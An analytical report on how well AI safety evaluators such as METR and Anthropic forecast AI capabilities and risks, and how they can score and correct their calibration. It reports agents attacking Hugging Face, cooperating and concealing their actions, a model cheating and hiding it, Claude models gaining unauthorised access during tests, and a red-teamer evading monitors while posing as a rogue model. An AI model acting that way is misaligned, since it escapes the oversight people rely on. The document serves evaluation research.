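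Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 include two lists of five tasks. Cotra was about 80% sure that AI would be able to do each task on the first list by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, and about 80% sure that it would be unable to do each task on the second. One task on the second list was writing, from scratch, a mathematics or theoretical computer science paper that a top journal or conference could accept. The forecast that AI would not manage this looks wrong, since Benjamin Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September. But as Cotra said when publishing the lists, someone who is 80% sure of five things should expect to be wrong about one, so the miss is a sign of good calibration if the other four forecasts on that list hold.

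Cotra's January median forecast for combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $110 billion, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had already passed $100 billion in July, so the median was probably too low again, but the outcome may well fall within Cotra's range.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that if the leading company fired all of its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This definition is precise, but no company will run that test, so whether the forecast comes true will be a matter of opinion. Others in the field told Cotra that 10% seemed high, though by March Cotra again thought it was about right.

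A METR researcher has also published a model that estimates when near-full automation will arrive. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, it is a simplified version of a model by the AI Futures Project. Agreement between the two models on a date would therefore be only weak confirmation of it.

### Misjudging how agents behave

Forecasts of what AI agents will choose to do are scarcer than forecasts of what they can do, and none of METR's include a number. In May 2026, METR predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", and its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June repeats the prediction. The following month, in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating and concealment, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse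 tendencies too. METR also warned that later models might learn to avoid detection.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated. In August, Cotra, one of the investigators, reported having been "very wrong about" five things before the investigation began: the number of agents involved, how much they communicated, what they were trying to achieve, how willing they were to help one another, and how far they went to hide what they had done. The incident was far more serious than Cotra had expected.

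Cotra's five mistakes count as about one bad forecast in judging whether evaluators underestimate how badly agents can behave. All five concern the same event, and someone who misjudged its scale would probably misjudge the communication and cooperation as well. They were also mistaken beliefs about something that had already happened, based on the little that OpenAI had disclosed. Cotra had not written them down as probabilities beforehand, and a list of surprises leaves out whatever Cotra had guessed correctly.

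The incident is also hard to use as a test of METR's two statements. Almost any outcome would fit the May prediction, as this incident seems to, because METR did not say what would count as "substantially more plausible" or when the coming months would end. The incident seems to count against the comfort METR took in June, but METR gave no probability for that either. Cotra's August forecast is easier to test because it gives a period. Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden rogue deployment within six months, which means by February 2027.

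Another forecast, about an ability that makes agents harder to monitor, has already failed. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. In its spring assessment, METR thought this would probably work because the most capable models could not reason through many steps without writing them down. *Think Fast*, a study that used data up to April 2026, had tried to forecast how long that would remain true. Its median prediction was that models' time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

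Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the level the researchers had expected for 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's no-CoT time horizon on the same task suite was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and cites an estimate of 30 minutes by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested only mathematics. The exact figure is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the bottom of the widest range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.

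### Expecting too much

Other forecasts have overestimated AI. The best-known example comes from a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

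AI slowed the programmers down by 19%, a figure that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also gives. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The programmers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and the economists 61. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

All three groups made the same mistake, despite having different training and different reasons to care about the answer. METR deserves credit for testing a belief that nearly everyone held, but none of the groups were AI evaluators, so the trial is evidence about beliefs in the wider field and not about METR's calibration.

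In November 2025, METR forecast that a tenfold speed-up at OpenAI was unlikely, partly because of the trial. The conclusion still held, but the trial's result was soon out of date. By February 2026, a follow-up study suggested that newer models were making programmers materially faster.

METR could not tell how much faster AI made the programmers, because the trial's design had stopped working. Some programmers declined to take part, or held back some tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. That removed the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so the measured benefit was probably too small. Many programmers had also started running several agents at once on different tasks, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

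METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids part of this problem by giving everyone the same task, so participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best. The task was to make a training script run faster, and participants were randomly assigned to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But one task is a narrow basis for a general claim, and the pilot did not compare either model with working without AI.

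Some people close to the field also expected too much of 2025. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. METR had just measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, but this was still far too slow to reach eight hours by August.

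### Whether the errors lean one way

The record does not show that evaluators consistently underestimate or overestimate AI. METR's limit for OpenAI held, its staff favored the correct answer to the 16-hour question, and Cotra's January median for the record time horizon is close to the latest figure. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, and the revenue forecast was too low.

Even the clearest run of errors in one direction within that set could easily be luck. Cotra forecast five benchmarks and was too high on about four. If you toss five coins, at least four will land the same way 37.5% of the time, and benchmark scores are more correlated than coin tosses, so a one-sided result is even more likely by chance.

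There is slightly more reason to suspect that evaluators underestimate how much agents misbehave without being told to, and how well they reason without writing their reasoning down. The Hugging Face incident surprised Cotra, and the forecast of unwritten reasoning was far too low. Both errors would make AI look safer than it is. Two cases are too few to estimate the size of a bias, but they are a reason to collect forecasts on these subjects in particular.

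The forecasts were not a random sample either. People who make public predictions about AI tend to have strong views about it, and they are more likely to write a retrospective when something has surprised them. The table would not include an evaluator who made a correct forecast but never published it.

METR also produces most of the numbers used to score its own staff's forecasts. The staff predicted what METR would report, and METR chose the new tasks and decides how to treat cheating. This is a problem even if everyone acts in good faith. By ErnestScribbler's estimate of the possible error in human working times, a reported 27 hours could mean anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The staff's 68% forecast would score equally well across that range, because they were forecasting METR's reported figure. An official who wanted to know whether AI could do two days' work unaided could still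 have been badly misinformed.

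## How an evaluator can measure its calibration

METR did not write most of its forecasts with scoring in mind. Several lacked a date or a probability, and METR's own measurements settled others. An evaluator can avoid these problems by planning how it will score a report before publishing it. The procedure is simple, but it may take years to produce a clear result, and it cannot directly test estimates of catastrophic risk.

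### From a report to a scored record

The evaluator starts by listing every judgment in its report that could turn out wrong. The judgments in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would be easy to list because its section on misaligned models sets out eight numbered claims, most with a verbal grade. One claim is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to be affecting a model's behaviour widely without Anthropic's knowledge.

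Listing the claims also exposes gaps in the reasoning between them. The "very unlikely" verdict has four supporting claims, each from a different kind of evidence, with two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each kind of evidence alone would reduce an even chance to 25% (odds of 1 to 3). If the four were independent, together they would reduce it to about 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). If they all reflected the same underlying facts, it would still be 25%. Without numbers, a reader cannot tell whether "very unlikely" is closer to 1.2% or 25%.

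Next, the evaluator turns each judgment into a resolvable forecast, with a probability, a date and criteria that an outsider could apply. This is often the hardest step. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* described a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR wanted to know whether AI progress would become three times as fast. It asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute measures progress by how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using older methods.

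No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so the definition relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value. Some participants' explanations still suggested that they had understood the terms differently. Evaluators should use simpler events where they can, even if those events capture less of what they care about.

The evaluator then registers the forecasts before anyone on its team has seen the results that will settle them. For forecasts about a test, that means before running the test. If a forecast contains confidential information, the evaluator can publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If it releases the file later, readers can check the file against the hash.

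Someone outside the team should decide which events happened, without seeing the probabilities. A second person should independently settle some of the same forecasts, as in the Canadian study, to show how often reasonable people disagree. If the evidence belongs to a company, the evaluator needs the company's agreement at the start that the person deciding the outcomes may see it. Otherwise, the company could withhold the evidence and prevent an embarrassing forecast from being settled.

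Finally, the evaluator calculates a Brier score, splits it into calibration and discrimination, and publishes the results. The published record should list every registered forecast, even those that are still open or that nobody could settle. It should also count the judgments that the evaluator could not turn into forecasts, because a good score on ten forecasts shows very little if the evaluator also made 60 judgments that nobody can score.

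### METR's risk judgments as forecasts

This procedure would substantially change the May 2026 risk report, where METR judged that agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments but "did not have the means" to make them highly robust. METR was more specific in its June progress report, writing that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or make one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

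The June wording is easier to test because it describes what the company would be doing to stop the agents. But it does not define "significant scale" or specify how long a deployment would have to survive, and neither version includes a probability. The table shows example forecasts based on these judgments. Their details and probabilities are invented, and METR might well choose different ones.

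| METR's judgment | A forecast that an outsider could settle | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | In 20 staged attempts on a copy of a company's systems, its best model from March 2026 at least once keeps ten agents running for 24 hours without the monitoring staff noticing | 40% |
| Agents did not have the means to make one highly robust | In the same exercise, at least one deployment survives for 72 hours after staff begin a high-priority effort to shut it down | 1% |
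| Robustness will increase substantially in the coming months | The company's best model from November 2026 passes the 72-hour test | 15% |

The staged exercise covers only means and opportunity. Researchers would instruct the model to attempt a rogue deployment, so its success would not show that it would try without instructions. The model could also fail because of poor elicitation. METR would need separate forecasts about motive, such as how many unprompted attempts a search of the company's records will find.

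Of the example probabilities, METR might find the 1% hardest to replace with its own estimate. Few careful evaluators would claim certainty about a system they had studied for a month, so although "did not have the means" sounds like zero, the chance that the statement is wrong could be anything from 0.01% to 1% or more. Suppose an evaluator makes the same statement about four companies twice a year for ten years, which is 80 statements. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance that at least one statement is wrong is about 0.8% if each has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, and about 55% if each has a 1% chance.

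Anthropic's ratings have the same problem. In an earlier report, Anthropic described overall risk as "very low, but higher than" for previous models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers could tell the estimate had risen, but not whether it had risen by 10% or tenfold. When METR agreed in November that the risks had been "low", the two organisations could have had very different numbers in mind.

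Verbal estimates of probability have misled even readers who could have asked for a number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. The officer who wrote the report had expected readers to understand the phrase as "not too good".

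### What rounding costs

Some experts defend vague language because they think exact numbers would suggest knowledge nobody has. In 2007, the U.S. National Intelligence Council said it avoided precise numerical ratings because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". If forecasters can't tell 60% from 70%, rounding both to "likely" shouldn't make their forecasts less accurate. It might even improve them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

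Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions in the Good Judgment Project. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a verbal label would cover. With three levels of confidence, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. Then they measured how much worse the Brier scores became. The table gives the average increase for each question.

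| Forecasters | Seven official U.S. intelligence terms | Seven equal ranges | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The two-category system corresponds to phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Verbal labels reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most, because their percentages contained the most information. For most people, though, a scale of seven well-defined terms was nearly as good as exact percentages. An evaluator that dislikes percentages could use such a scale if it publishes the range each term covers.

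The superforecasters' losses look larger than they are because their scores were so close to zero. If a forecaster gives a 98% probability to an event that happens, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83.3% increases the score about seventyfold, but only to 0.028, which is still very good.

Superforecasters lost much less accuracy with the official terms than with seven equal ranges. The two scales differ mainly at the ends, where the official terms reserve narrow ranges for "remote" and "almost certain" events, while the lowest equal range runs from 0 to 14%. Safety evaluators make many of their most important statements about probabilities in that lowest range.

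Ordinary forecasters were not clearly good at distinguishing between extreme probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges and rounded these forecasters' most extreme probabilities to the midpoint of their range, the average Brier score got 3.4% worse but the median improved slightly. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, both the average and median scores improved. Superforecasters lost accuracy from this rounding under both rules. So an evaluator should not assume that its staff can tell 2% from 8% until it has scored enough of their forecasts to check.

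Nothing in the study suggests that anyone can distinguish 0.01% from 1%. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories, each about nine percentage points wide. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and they did not cover rare catastrophes. The best argument for putting a number on "did not have the means" is therefore that readers would know what the evaluator was claiming, even if the number was as rough as "below 1%", which would at least rule out 5%.

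Friedman and colleagues simulated what would happen if a reader replaced each word with the middle of its range, rather than randomly assigning people to use words or numbers. They did this because a verbal forecast can't be scored when nobody can tell whether "high confidence" meant 70% or 90%. The people who benefited most from precision had answered more questions, received training or worked in teams. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers allowed for forecasting accuracy, so an evaluator would not need to hire statisticians.

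### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose an evaluator makes 40 forecasts at 90% and 32 of them come true. A calibrated forecaster would expect 36, and would get 32 or fewer about 4% of the time if the outcomes were independent, so this result is reasonable evidence of overconfidence. But an evaluator whose 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time in the long run would often get more than 32 right by luck, which would make its overconfidence harder to detect.

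| Forecasts made at 90% | Misses that would happen to a calibrated forecaster less than 5% of the time | Chance of that many misses if only 80% really come true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more | 12% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 37% |
| 40 | 8 or more | 56% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 87% |

Finding no error in a small set of forecasts is weak evidence of good calibration. An evaluator with 40 forecasts would have little better than an even chance of detecting an error of ten percentage points, and one with ten forecasts would almost certainly miss it.

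These figures assume that the forecasts succeed or fail separately, which is unlikely if several of them concern the same model. Suppose the 40 forecasts consist of eight groups of five, one group for each model, and that outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for correlated judges, applied to each group, gives the effective number of forecasts:

Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 13

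Here n is the number of forecasts, m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 13 independent forecasts at 90%, a calibrated forecaster would miss three or more about 13% of the time. So the 80% success rate that looked suspicious in 40 independent forecasts could easily be bad luck.

As with correlated judges, adding more forecasts about the same model soon stops helping. An evaluator would learn more about its calibration from one forecast on each of 40 models than from 40 forecasts on one model. But testing 40 models might take years, and errors that affect the whole field would still make the forecasts correlated.

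Friedman and colleagues had 888,328 forecasts, but so many concerned the same events that they averaged them by question and treated them as 380 observations. An evaluator that reports thousands of individual staff predictions should do the same.

### Scoring upper limits

Evaluators sometimes forecast a quantity, such as a time horizon, by giving an upper limit instead of a probability. If the limit is a 97.5th percentile, like METR's for OpenAI, the true value should exceed it in one forecast out of 40 on average. Suppose an evaluator sets such limits for four companies and two exceed them. If the results were independent, the chance of two or more exceedances would be about 0.4%, so this outcome would be strong evidence that the limits were too low. If one technical advance helped all four companies, so that their results moved completely together, the chance would be 2.5%.

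It takes much longer to discover that limits are too high. An evaluator that always sets limits far too high will never see one exceeded, but a calibrated evaluator could easily go dozens of forecasts without seeing one exceeded either. If 97.5% limits are set correctly and are independent, the chance that every one holds drops below 5% only after about 120 forecasts.

A better scoring rule penalizes limits that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a 97.5% limit on a time horizon, the penalty is 0.025 points for each hour the result falls below the limit and 0.975 points for each hour it exceeds the limit. If the limit is 20 hours, the penalty is 0.2 points for a result of 12 hours and 7.8 points for a result of 28 hours. If the evaluator had set the limit at 100 hours to be safe, the penalty for the 12-hour result would have been 2.2 points.

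Under this rule, raising the limit slightly increases the penalty by 0.025 per hour if the result is below the limit, and reduces it by 0.975 per hour if the result is above. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the result has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the limit, so an evaluator minimises its expected penalty by stating the limit it really believes.

For some quantities, the evaluator must also decide in advance what will count as the true value. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration as roughly 1.3 to 3, but nobody will observe the true speed-up directly. To score this range, METR would have to state the probability that the true value falls within it and name a later measurement to treat as the true value, preferably one that used different tests.

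### Why estimates of catastrophe cannot be scored

If no catastrophe happens, an evaluator that put the chance at 1% and one that put it at 0.01% will have Brier scores that differ by only 0.0001. Even a small difference in how they forecast ordinary events would outweigh that.

To test directly whether the risk of catastrophe is under 1% per trial, an evaluator would need about 300 independent trials without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of getting through n trials without one would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after about 300 trials. A claim that the risk is under 0.01% would require about 30,000 such trials.

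If each six-month period at each of four companies counts as one trial, 300 trials would take more than 37 years. By then, the companies would have replaced their models many times, so a clean record on old models would be poor evidence about new ones. The trials would also not be independent, since a weakness in a shared training method could affect all four companies at once. If a catastrophe did happen, the evaluator would learn only after the harm that its estimate had probably been too low.

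### Indirect tests

An evaluator can still score forecasts of events that are related to catastrophes but more common. One option is precursor events, which are smaller failures that might come before a large one. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents and how to anticipate them. He said that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

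Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to count even serious incidents. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, it discovered a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

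An evaluator could forecast how many such incidents the next search will find, but it would have to define the rate carefully. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in about 120 million. The second search covered many kinds of records in which such incidents were much less likely, so the lower rate does not mean that the models had become safer. The four incidents were not independent either, because all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet.

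The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how well it looks for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a serious problem, noting that the company did not notice the internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Even an evaluator that forecast every incident correctly would not have shown that it knew how often a small incident grows into a disaster.

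Conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y will follow with this probability") test a later part of the chain and can also show why people disagree. In the 2025 pilot, experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration and superforecasters gave 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. So they seemed to disagree mostly about whether AI would reach that level, which a test could help settle.

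The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each of four extreme outcomes, such as a large disaster or world energy use doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap. These medians are rough because there were only 18 participants, but they suggest that no result on a test of research ability would have made the two groups agree about the danger.

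A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, an evaluator needs to write about 200 forecasts to get 40 it can score. Sometimes researchers can create the condition themselves. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic for METR's spring assessment, pretending to be a malicious Claude model that wanted to launch a rogue deployment. METR reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR could have registered a forecast of each result beforehand.

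Such an exercise doesn't show whether a real model would try. An evaluator could estimate that probability separately and multiply the two, much as Anthropic divides risk into the chance that misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. But small errors compound in a long calculation. If each of three factors is half its true value, the final estimate is an eighth of the true figure.

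Predicting test results is the quickest way to build a forecasting record. Before testing a new model, evaluators can forecast its scores on dozens of tasks and learn the answers within days. This would show how well they understand what models can do under test conditions, and whether their errors tend to run in one direction. It would not check their assumptions about how test scores relate to real harm. Skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting catastrophic risk at all, since forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views about long-run danger.

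None of these methods can test for dangers that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's case about misalignment covers eight specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that the company knew those eight when it prepared its defences, so success against them would be poor evidence of how it would handle an unexpected one. Forecasts have the same weakness, because an evaluator can register a probability only for an event it has imagined. If every evaluator has overlooked the same danger, they could all still have excellent scores.

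### Caution and calibration

Some people would object that a safety evaluator should deliberately overstate the risk instead of aiming for calibration. If it wrongly calls a model safe, many people could die, whereas a false alarm may only delay a product.

The difference in harm between a catastrophe and a delay is a good reason to act on small probabilities, but not to misreport them. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as harmful as a delay that would prevent it. Delaying the model is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. This threshold already includes all the caution that the difference in harm justifies. If an evaluator believes the risk is 0.05% but reports 0.5% to be safe, an official who uses the 0.1% threshold will unknowingly count the same caution twice and delay a model that the official's own standard would have allowed.

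Overstating also makes it harder to compare models. An official who learns that an evaluator always exaggerates will start to discount its warnings, including those about models that are more dangerous.

Anthropic's August rating shows how a risk rating can mix probability with caution. In the report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims implied that the risk it had analysed was "very low", but it rated the risk as "low", "in an abundance of caution", because of increased uncertainty. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic still believed the risk was "very low" and added a safety margin, or whether the uncertainty had changed its estimate.

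Uncertainty about an argument can justify a higher probability estimate. Suppose a company is 90% sure of an argument that puts the risk at 0.1%, and thinks the risk would be 5% if the argument were wrong. Its overall estimate should be 0.59%, almost six times the argument's figure. Ordinary calibration justifies this increase without any appeal to caution. Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating for essentially this reason.

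Officials may treat a 1% risk as if it were zero. An evaluator that expects this can publish its recommendation next to its probability, for example by writing that the risk is about 1% and that it would not accept more than 0.1%. Others could then accept the estimate and dispute the threshold, or the reverse. An evaluator can also be openly cautious by giving a 97.5% upper limit. Readers then know how much caution the figure includes and can check over time whether it was right.

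Separating the two still leaves a temptation to exaggerate. Nobody can score a catastrophe estimate directly, so an evaluator could inflate it without being caught, even if its other forecasts were honest. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic changed the wording of two of its risk thresholds in the August report. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. An evaluator could make such changes easier to spot by registering the threshold along with its forecast before testing the model.

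## How an evaluator can correct its calibration

A scored record can show that an evaluator's forecasts tend to err in one direction, but the evaluator still has to decide how to correct them. Feedback, training and recalibration can improve one organisation's judgment. They are much less effective against an error that every evaluator makes, which is usually discovered only when someone uses a different method or starts from a different belief.

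### Feedback, training and recalibration

Showing forecasters their scores seems to do little to improve their calibration. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project regularly saw their scores, yet they were no better calibrated in their second or third year than in their first. This may be because a Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident, since both raise it. An evaluator should therefore tell its staff the direction of their errors on each subject as well as their scores. For example, someone who learns that only 70% of their 90% forecasts came true has a reason to be less confident next time.

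The evidence for training is better, since an hour of it halved overconfidence among people working alone. But trainees learn general habits, and they still won't know how fast AI will improve next year.

Recalibration changes the published number without requiring anyone to think differently, as the Canadian formula did to correct underconfidence. It takes very little effort once an evaluator has enough scored forecasts, but the correction may stay in use after the conditions that justified it have changed.

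Suppose an evaluator forecasts the record time horizon six months ahead. The record is 10 hours, and the evaluator assumes it doubles every six months, so it forecasts 20. But horizons have begun to double every three months, and the record reaches 40 hours. The evaluator concludes that it should double its forecasts. For its next forecast, also six months ahead, its old method gives 80 hours, so it publishes 160.

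| What happens next | Forecast before correction | Published forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fast pace continues | 80 hours | 160 hours | 160 hours |
| The pace falls back to one doubling every six months | 80 hours | 160 hours | 80 hours |
| The fast pace continues, and the staff have already allowed for it | 160 hours | 320 hours | 160 hours |

If the forecasters have also learned from their mistake, the correction can overshoot even if the pace of AI stays the same, because the evaluator then counts the acceleration twice.

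If the evaluator cannot tell whether the fast pace will last, it could apply half the correction, multiplying by about 1.4 instead of 2. It would publish 113 hours and, assuming the staff had not already adjusted, miss by a factor of 1.4 at either pace instead of risking a miss by a factor of 2. The evaluator should also record each forecast before correcting it. If the uncorrected forecasts start to do better, it can drop the correction.

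Recalibration also carries over any errors in the outcomes it is based on. An evaluator that corrected its forecasts using METR's reported time horizons would get better at predicting METR's figures, even if those figures were wrong.

### Different methods and blind replication

Adding a second method can reduce error more than adding many evaluators that use the same one. If two evaluators use nearly the same method, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for correlated judges, averaging their estimates leaves 90% of a single evaluator's error variance, and averaging any number of such evaluators cannot reduce it below 80%. If the second evaluator instead used a different method and the correlation were 0.2, averaging the two would leave 60%. Even if the new method had twice the error variance of the old one, the pair would do about as well as two evaluators using the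 old method.

Evaluators of AI could combine several methods, such as timed tasks, trials in which people work with and without a model, and reviews of work that a model has done for real users. METR's 2025 trial shows the benefit of using more than one method. AI slowed experienced programmers down in that trial, but an official who had seen only the test results would probably have expected it to make them much faster.

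Using several methods is expensive, and the results come in different units. When the methods disagree, someone has to work out whether one is wrong or whether they measured different things. Several methods can also fail together. A model might recognise every test and behave differently from how it would in normal use, or a company might give every evaluator the same faulty version of the model.

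In a blind replication, a second team repeats a test without knowing the first team's result. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often exposes mistakes in how the original team ran a test, or a model's unexpected sensitivity to small changes in wording. Blinding matters because people who know the expected answer may stop looking for mistakes once they reach it, as physicists may have done when measuring the speed of light.

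According to the forum, assessors more commonly repeat only the tests whose results raise concerns, such as those that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but nobody rechecks the reassuring results they expected. An evaluator could fix this by also repeating some randomly chosen tests.

Replication takes time and computing power, and the second team needs a nearly identical version of the model, which a company may be unwilling to share. A perfect replication also reproduces any flaw in the method, so a team that reran METR's calculation before March 2026 would have repeated the same mistaken penalty.

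### Dissents that readers can score

An evaluator can also publish its staff's disagreements, so that readers know the experts were divided and can later check who was right. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous. One challenger can free others to disagree, even if that challenger is wrong.

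American intelligence estimates have included dissents for decades. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Raymond Garthoff, describes how Air Force intelligence used them during the Cold War. In 1960, most agencies thought the Soviet Union wanted its forces mainly to deter an attack. The Air Force dissented, warning of a critical 24 months in which Soviet leaders might feel strong enough to press their advantage. The Cuban missile crisis that followed arose from Soviet weakness and ended with the Soviet Union backing down. The Air Force still argued, in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years, that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority.

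The Air Force was right at least once, however. In 1966, it disagreed with the official view that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles and bombers. The other agencies accepted its position three years later.

A dissenter who always expects more danger will be right whenever the majority expects too little. Readers can tell whether such a dissenter had insight or was just habitually pessimistic only if they have the dissenter's whole record, preferably with probabilities. An evaluator could publish the range of its staff's probabilities next to its official verdict, much as a METR researcher did with the informal poll on time horizons. But a company could then quote whichever employee was most reassuring. Dissents also will not expose an assumption that nobody in the organisation doubts, as the Iraq estimate showed.

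### Assigned critics and real ones

If everyone on a team agrees, its manager can ask someone to argue the other side. Nemeth doubted that this would work as well as real disagreement. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which groups of four discussed an injury case by computer. All the participants favoured low compensation. Some then read arguments for a high amount from a person who apparently believed them, while others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had apparently asked to play devil's advocate. People who faced the real dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their original view.

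Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found a similar result even when the group knew that the devil's advocate held the view in question. Participants thought of more and better solutions to a management problem only when the dissenter had spoken up without being asked. This suggests that the result isn't only due to people not taking an actor seriously.

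These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested the latter in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, where 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member received only part of the information needed to identify the best one. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began divided found the best candidate significantly more often, even when every member started with a wrong choice. The main reason was that they discussed the candidates more intensively.

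The evidence is mixed. In Stasser and Titus's original experiment on unshared information, only 12% of the groups meant to start out divided chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of those meant to start out united, though the design may not have divided the groups reliably. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, perhaps by giving the discussion more structure. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in which real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups looking mainly for evidence that supported their favourite option.

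An assigned critic is probably better than no critic but worse than a sincere one, and a team can have both kinds. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey found that groups with real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less likely to keep investing in a losing option. But in an experiment with 25 groups, described in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that groups with a devil's advocate stated better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans than groups that debated two opposing proposals.

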